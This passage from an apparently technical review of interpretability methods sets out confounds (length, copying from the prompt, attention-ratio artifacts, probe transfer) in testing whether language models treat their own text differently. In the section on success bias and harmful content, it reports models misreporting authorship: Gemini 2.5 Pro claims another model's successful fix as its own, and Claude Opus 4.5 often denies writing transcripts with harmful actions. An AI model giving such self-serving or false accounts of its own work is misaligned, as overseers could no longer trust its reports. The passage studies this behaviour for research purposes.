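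8. Calculate each comparison separately for every prompt, then average over the prompts. For the reciprocal design, this means one value of D per prompt. To find the uncertainty, resample whole prompts, not individual tokens, because the tokens in a reply depend on each other. Marklová and colleagues had about 93,000 tokens in each condition of their first experiment but only 1,089 poems, and they resampled poems.

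9. If a difference remains, test its cause by patching, as described after the table.

| Measure | Calculation | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | −ln p for each reply token | D is positive for any two different models at temperature 1 |
| Output entropy | −Σ p ln p after each reply token | Responds to the surprise of earlier tokens |
| State distance | Length of h − h′ divided by the length of h | Works only where the reply tokens are identical |
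| Attention to the prompt and to own output | Total attention weight on the tokens of each | The share on own output tends to grow as the reply gets longer |
| Probe score | Output of a classifier trained on other prompts | May reflect style or quality |

In the formula for state distance, h is the hidden state at a reply token in the replay, and h′ is the hidden state at the same token in another condition. When the replies differ, as when each model writes its own, they have no matching tokens to compare, so a researcher would use the other measures.

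Comparing attention weights takes more care because the number of reply tokens the network can attend to grows with the reply, from ten at the tenth token to a hundred at the hundredth. Comparisons should therefore use the same position in replies to the same prompt. Much of the weight that doesn't go to reply tokens may fall on the first token of the sequence, so that token is best counted separately. Fast attention software often doesn't return the weights, and switching to a slower version that does changes the rounding, so this measure needs its own noise floor.

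A probe can fit its training data by chance, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and a study may have only a few hundred texts. Ardoin and colleagues limited this risk by using a simple linear classifier with a statistical correction for having many numbers and few examples. In the reciprocal design, the researcher can train each model's probe on answers by that model and several other writers, then test it on the other model's answers. If the probe works only on writers in its training data, it has learned their styles.

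The researcher should choose the patching step based on the difference they want to explain. To test the intention view, they can let the model process its whole reply, then overwrite the cached keys and values at the question with those from another question of the same length. This can't change the measures at the reply's own tokens, so the researcher has to look at what follows, such as the entropy of a continuation or the answer to a fixed question about who wrote the reply. To test the label view, they can replace the states at the role tags with those from a run where the reply is in the user's turn, before the model processes the reply. To test the text view, they can steer the model along a direction for surprise without changing any tokens.

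Each patch needs two controls. The first is a patch from a second run on the same question, which should change nothing beyond the noise floor. The second is a patch from a differently worded question that asks for the same thing, which shows how much disruption patching itself causes. If the second control has as much effect as the patch with a different plan, the result is not evidence for the intention view.

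### Results that would count against each view

A difference between an original run and its exact replay would count against the no-difference view only if it persisted with identical token IDs, higher precision and a fixed order of additions, and pointed in the same direction on new prompts. If a probe could still distinguish the original run from the replay under these conditions, that would be strong evidence against the view, although a hidden change in the input or the software would remain the most likely explanation. Differences in the other seven conditions don't count against the view.

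The text view would be hard to defend if the model still treated its own replies differently from other text that was equally surprising and similar in style, in the same turn and after the same prompt. It would also be hard to defend if moving a reply to the user's turn changed the measures even though each token remained equally surprising. The view would gain support if the effect disappeared in the paraphrase condition, provided that paraphrases by the model itself and by another model gave different results. Researchers also need to match the texts for length and overlap with the prompt.

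A positive D when all the answers are in the assistant's turn would be the strongest evidence against the label view, because the label is the same in all four cases and can't produce the difference by itself. Results from G. and Lindsey's five models already rule out the version of the view in which only the label matters. A weaker version, in which the label adds to other effects, would fail if neither moving equally surprising text between turns nor patching the role tags had any effect.

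The intention view predicts that changing the model's plan will change how it treats its existing reply, even when every token stays the same. The view would lose its main support if patches that reliably changed the model's preferred answer had no such effect. If the model's own text kept an equally large advantage after the researcher removed the prompt, that would also be hard for the view to explain, because the network would have no plan from the question to compare with the reply. If a patch did change the result, the researcher would still need to show that it hadn't changed how the model represented the question's meaning.

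## Text length, overlap with the input and other confounds

A model's own text usually differs from other text in ways that have nothing to do with who wrote it. A reply comes after its prompt, for example, and it often repeats words from the prompt. Researchers who overlook such differences can mistake a gap in surprise, attention or hidden states for an effect of authorship.

### Length and position

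Later tokens have more context, so they are usually easier to predict. Suppose a model's surprisal is 3 nats at each of the first 10 tokens of any text and 1 nat at every later token, whoever wrote it. A person's 20-token message then has an average surprisal of 2 nats, and the model's 100-token reply has an average of 1.2. The model's own text appears easier for it to predict only because a larger share of its tokens come late. If the researcher cuts the reply to 20 tokens, its average is also 2 nats.

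Text length also confounds averages of hidden states. The longer the text, the larger the share of states that come from positions with a lot of preceding context. A probe could therefore appear to distinguish authors when it has only learned to separate long texts from short ones.

In *Represented but misread*, the AI-written chat messages differed considerably in length from the students' messages, so Laubrock kept the first 25 words of each and discarded shorter messages. For the newspaper texts, GPT-5.4 had to match the original article's length and number of paragraphs.

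Truncating texts to the same number of words can still leave clues about their original length. After 25 words, a 27-word message is nearly complete, while a 60-word message breaks off in the middle. Discarding short messages also limits the results to people's longer ones. Because 25 words can make up more tokens in one text than in another, a study of hidden states should cut texts by tokens.

Longer texts also give a classifier more evidence. If a classifier labels 60% of tokens correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time with 11 tokens and 98% with 101. Ardoin and colleagues used such a vote to distinguish texts from two steered copies of a model. For Llama-3.2-1B on question answering, the F1 score was 72.0% for single tokens and 85.3% for whole texts of up to 512 tokens. With independent errors, the score for whole texts would have been close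 to 100%, so errors within a text must be correlated. No simple formula can therefore correct for length, so the texts being compared should be equally long.

Even texts of equal length can differ in position. If a 20-token question gets a 20-token reply, every token of the reply can attend to the whole question, but no token of the question can attend to the reply. The best control is to place both texts after the same prompt and compare the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Where this isn't possible, a researcher can fit a statistical model to individual tokens:

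surprise = β₀ + β₁ × own + β₂ × ln t + β₃ × ln c + u + error

Here "own" is 1 if the tested model wrote the token and 0 otherwise, t is the token's position in its text, c is the number of tokens before the text, and u is an adjustment for each text. β₁ estimates the difference between the model's own tokens and other tokens at the same position and with the same amount of earlier context.

This works only if the two kinds of text cover similar positions. If every human text ends by token 20, the estimate for later tokens depends entirely on the assumed curve. The curve may also differ between writers. Cao and colleagues found that surprise rose along base models' continuations but stayed level or fell along human ones. A single β₁ can't capture this difference, so the researcher would also need an own × ln t term.

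### Words copied from the prompt

A summary repeats names and phrases from its source, and the model can predict these easily because they are already in its context. Suppose a model and a person each write a 20-word summary of the same article, and copied words have a surprisal of 0.2 nats and new words 2 nats, whoever writes them.

| Writer | Copied words | New words | Average surprise, all words | Average surprise, new words only |
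|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 | 5 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Person | 5 | 15 | 1.55 | 2 |

The gap of 0.90 nats comes entirely from how much each writer copied. Copying also makes hidden states in the reply resemble those in the prompt, because a copied word starts from the same embedding as its earlier occurrence and attention can bring in information from that occurrence.

A layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and some heads specialize in copying. Suppose a prompt mentions "Poolbeg power station", the reply has just reached "Poolbeg", and each of these words is one token. In an early layer, one head lets each position store the token before it, so the state at "power" in the prompt records that "Poolbeg" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the reply's "Poolbeg" has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "power" and makes that word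 more likely to come next. Other copying heads, called retrieval heads, fetch relevant words from a long prompt. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found both kinds of head in many models.

These heads respond to repetition in the same way whether the model or a person wrote the text. They can also copy from earlier parts of the reply, so a repetitive reply may seem predictable even if it doesn't overlap with the prompt.

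Copying may partly explain why perplexity separated Llama's summaries from the BBC's when the article was in the prompt. If Llama copied more of the article's wording than the BBC's writers did, that alone would have lowered the perplexity of its summaries. But the classifier trained on hidden states also worked without the article in the prompt. Copying during processing can't explain that result, because attention had no article to copy from. The classifier could still have detected a tendency to use the article's phrases as part of Llama's style.

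One control is to match the texts for n-gram overlap, the share of a text's n-word sequences that also appear in the prompt. If the prompt contains "The old power station closed in 2017", all four two-word sequences in "The old power station closed" appear in it, but only two of the five in "The old plant shut in 2017" do. The researcher would compare only summaries with similar shares, for several values of n, because single words can overlap when longer phrases don't. This misses paraphrases such as "plant" for "power station", so matching the facts helps too. Laubrock matched the facts in the newspaper articles by requiring GPT-5.4 to include all the names, places, dates and numbers that another model had extracted from the original.

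Another control would place both summaries in the table after an unrelated article. The copied words would then lose their advantage, and the gap would disappear. But an unrelated article also removes any plan the model had formed for the summary, so the intention view predicts a change too. A better replacement would be a second article that reports the same events in different words.

The researcher can also leave copied words out of the average while keeping them in the context, as in the last column of the table. This removes their direct contribution to the average, but an easily predicted word can still lower the entropy of the next prediction. Among the remaining words, a person might add background knowledge where the model adds only connecting words, so the new words could differ in how predictable they are for reasons unrelated to who wrote them.

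### Attention to the prompt and to the reply

Some researchers measure directly how much a model attends to its input and how much to its own output. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did this to detect claims in a reply that the source doesn't support. For each head, they divide the total attention weight on the context by the number of context tokens, and the weight on the reply by the number of reply tokens so far. The lookback ratio is

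LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

where A(context) and A(new) are the two averages. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5 regardless of length. But many heads don't. Suppose a head always puts 60% of its attention on the context and 40% on the reply.

| Context tokens | Reply tokens so far | A(context) | A(new) | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.43 |
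| 6 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.0006 | 0.133 | 0.004 |

The ratio ranges from nearly zero to nearly one even though the head divides its attention in the same way each time. Comparisons of the ratio therefore need matched positions and prompts, as comparisons of raw attention weights do.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions using supplied documents. GPT-4o marked unsupported passages, and the researchers trained a linear classifier to detect them from the ratios of all 1,024 attention heads. When trained on question answering and tested on summaries, this classifier had an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 83.6% for the best classifier based on hidden states. In the opposite direction, a classifier based on hidden states did better, with 84.7% compared with 82.0%. For fixed windows of eight tokens, the ratio classifier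 did better in both directions, with about 66% compared with less than 60%.

The model wrote both the supported and the unsupported passages, so these results don't show that attention heads distinguish tokens by who wrote them. A low ratio could mean that a head attends more to recent tokens. A researcher could test for an effect of authorship by replacing the reply with another writer's text of the same length and overlap with the input, then checking whether the ratio changes.

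Later studies found the measure less general than it first appeared. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), Lookback Lens had the lowest F1 scores of the methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tended to label everything as supported and seemed to perform poorly on long inputs.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the ratios of heads with the same layer and number had a correlation of only 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, was near its maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. The low correlation is unsurprising because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Shuffling them, along with the weights that combine their outputs, doesn't change the layer's function.

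A study that gives two models each other's text therefore can't compare them head by head. Chuang and colleagues had this problem when they applied their classifier to the 13B version of Llama 2, which has 1,600 heads. They fitted a linear map from its heads to those of the 7B model, and the classifier then reached an AUROC of 73.5% to 78.2%, compared with about 84% for one trained on the 13B model itself. To study authorship, it would be simpler to identify the relevant heads separately in each model using one set of texts, then test them on another.

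### Averages over prompts and replies

Averaging hidden states over tokens is a common way to represent a text, but it can work differently for prompts and replies. In an experiment with image captions, Wang, Isola and Cheung found that averaging over a reply matched the images better (a score of 0.41) than using any single position in it (0.29 at best). Averaging over the prompt was no better than using one of its best tokens near the end. They conclude that generation makes the caption's meaning easier to recover from the hidden states.

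The design doesn't isolate the effect of generation, because the two averages cover different words with different amounts of context. Every prompt began with "Imagine what it would look like to see:", followed by the caption. The sample caption, about a closed power station, has only seven words. Later tokens can't change earlier states, so the states at the opening words are the same for every caption and can't help distinguish one image from another. All 128 tokens of the reply, however, can attend to the complete caption.

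The replies also overlap with the prompt. On average, they began with a generic opening, then restated the prompt, recalled facts and described the scene. The restatement repeats the caption's words, and the network can process each repeated word with the whole caption as context. Wang, Isola and Cheung cite earlier work in which repeating a prompt improved embeddings, the vectors that represent a text, even though the model generated nothing. The recalled facts add information about the scene, such as the city where the power station is located.

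The choice of layer may also have widened the gap. The main comparison uses the final layer for both kinds of state, but an appendix shows that prompt states match the images best in middle layers, while late layers work well for generated states. A fairer comparison would use the best layer for each kind of state, chosen using separate captions.

Wang, Isola and Cheung ruled out the possibility that averaging raises the score merely by reducing noise. They added random noise to the averaged states 100 times and found that the original average scored higher when captions and images matched, but not when they shuffled the pairs. They also used a corrected version of CKA, because the standard version can give high values for unrelated data when hidden states have many dimensions and there are few samples. These checks show that the match reflects meaning, but not whether that meaning comes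 from generation or from the additional text.

Two other results suggest that the text accounts for much of it. When the researchers shuffled the generated words and ran them through the model again, the match fell but stayed above chance, even though the model had never written the words in that order. OLMo's better match on Qwen's descriptions shows that averaging also works well on text the model only reads.

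The characteristic rises and falls in the match along a reply disappeared when a different model processed the reply. Wang, Isola and Cheung infer that the pattern depends on how a model processes its own generated tokens. But the result can at most show that the text suits the model that wrote it, not that generating the text matters, because the no-difference view predicts that an exact replay would reproduce the pattern in the original model.

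A direct test would give Qwen one of three 128-token texts after each caption: a replay of its own description, a person's description, or the caption repeated. If the person's description helped as much as the replay, the benefit would come from having a description, whoever wrote it. If the repeated caption also helped as much, the benefit would not depend on new information about the scene.

### Success, harmful content and hidden tags

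When asked who wrote a text, models can also rely on cues that happen to be associated with a writer. In their study of prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues tested this with records of models working on 50 programming problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, showed a success bias, meaning they were more likely to claim a record as their own if the solution worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process".

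A model that tends to label successful records as its own can appear to recognize its own work. Suppose a model labels every successful record as its own and every failed one as another model's, regardless of who wrote it. If it solved 70% of the problems and the other models solved 40%, it would correctly label 70% of its own records and 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. With the two success rates reversed, its balanced accuracy would be 35%. Comparing successes only with successes and failures only with failures would bring its balanced accuracy to 50%.

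Harmful content is a similar confound. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts in which the assistant had taken seriously harmful actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written the earlier messages in 88% of cases. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had produced, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny its own harmful actions. A model that always denied writing harmful messages would get the same result. In their experiment with inserted reasoning, moving from harmless preferences to questions about ethics and AI safety raised Opus's resistance from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertions fell from 67% to 53%. Opus often treated the inserted argument as its own mistake.

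Formatting can be an even more misleading cue because researchers may never see it. Inspect stored identifiers from OpenAI's servers separately from the text of GPT-5.2's messages. When it sent saved conversations to another model as plain text, it attached these identifiers to the end of each message, encoded in hidden tags.

In chat logs, Claude Opus 4.5's attribution rate, a summary of its answers about authorship, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. In the programming records, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but the difference was only four records out of 47. Researchers can reduce the problem by sending all texts, including the tested model's own, through the same software.

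The choice of other writers can also affect the results. When Wang and colleagues tested a Claude model on these records and on simulated conversations, they left out those by other Claude models because their styles were nearly identical. They made no similar exclusion when testing GPT or Gemini models, so the Claude models may have had an easier task, which complicates comparisons between developers.

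Attempts to remove style cues can add new ones. In the test where all models received the same conversations, several models rated replacement turns as slightly more suspicious when another model had paraphrased them or imitated a different model's style. A null result can also mean that the stylistic difference was too small to detect. Gemma 3 27B reported only 1% of inserted texts written in capital letters, but 96% of those written in an exaggerated, cutesy internet style. Researchers should therefore include easy cases to check that a test can detect any difference.

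### Probes trained on supplied text

If generated text had distinctive hidden states, a probe trained on supplied text might fail on it. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) tested how well probes transfer between the two. They trained probes to detect unsupported claims in news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions. The generated examples came from a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The supplied examples were human-written texts that people or software had made inaccurate by changing either the text or its source.

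The table gives F1 scores, with the source of the training examples before the arrow and the source of the test examples after it.

| Task | Generated → generated | Supplied → generated | Generated → supplied | Supplied → supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On generated text, the probes trained on supplied text did worse in all three tasks. The drop is more serious than it looks, because even random guessing can get a high F1 when unsupported claims are common. Guessing at the best fixed rate scored 0.43 on the generated summaries, 0.79 on the dialogues and 0.71 on the restaurant descriptions. The restaurant probe trained on supplied text was therefore no better than guessing.

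But the two kinds of examples differed in more than whether the model had generated them. The supplied texts contained errors that had been inserted using people and software, and these may not resemble the mistakes a model makes. For news, the supplied set was also smaller, with 1,778 examples compared with 4,684, and its annotators had followed different instructions. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference in instructions may explain the score of 0.17. Since half of the supplied summaries contained errors, labeling every one as inaccurate would have scored 0.67, so the probe must have missed most of the errors. It may have ranked the summaries sensibly but had too high a threshold for reporting an error. An AUROC would show whether this was the case.

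The results for the other two tasks also count against a special state for generated text, because probes trained on generated text did about as well on supplied text. If generating text had changed how the network represents errors, transfer should have been difficult in both directions. The asymmetry is easier to explain if the deliberate errors were simpler or less varied than the natural ones, so that a probe trained on them learned too little.

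CH-Wang and colleagues also ran the 13B model's replies through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and trained probes on the resulting states. They found no significant difference in how well the probes detected unsupported claims, although the 7B and 70B models had only read the replies. A model's states can therefore contain the information the probes used even if the model didn't generate the text. The three models are closely related, so this doesn't show that probes would work equally well on a model from another family.

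A cleaner test of transfer would use natural errors from two models. Both models would summarize the same articles, the same annotators would label all the summaries, and the researcher would balance the types of error, the lengths and the overlap with the articles. The researcher would then give each model all the summaries as prompts and train two probes per model, one on its states for its own summaries and one on its states for the other model's. If each probe worked equally well on both sets, the drop that CH-Wang and colleagues found would probably be due to the artificial errors. If transfer still failed in both models, the researcher would need to check whether differences in style or predictability were responsible.
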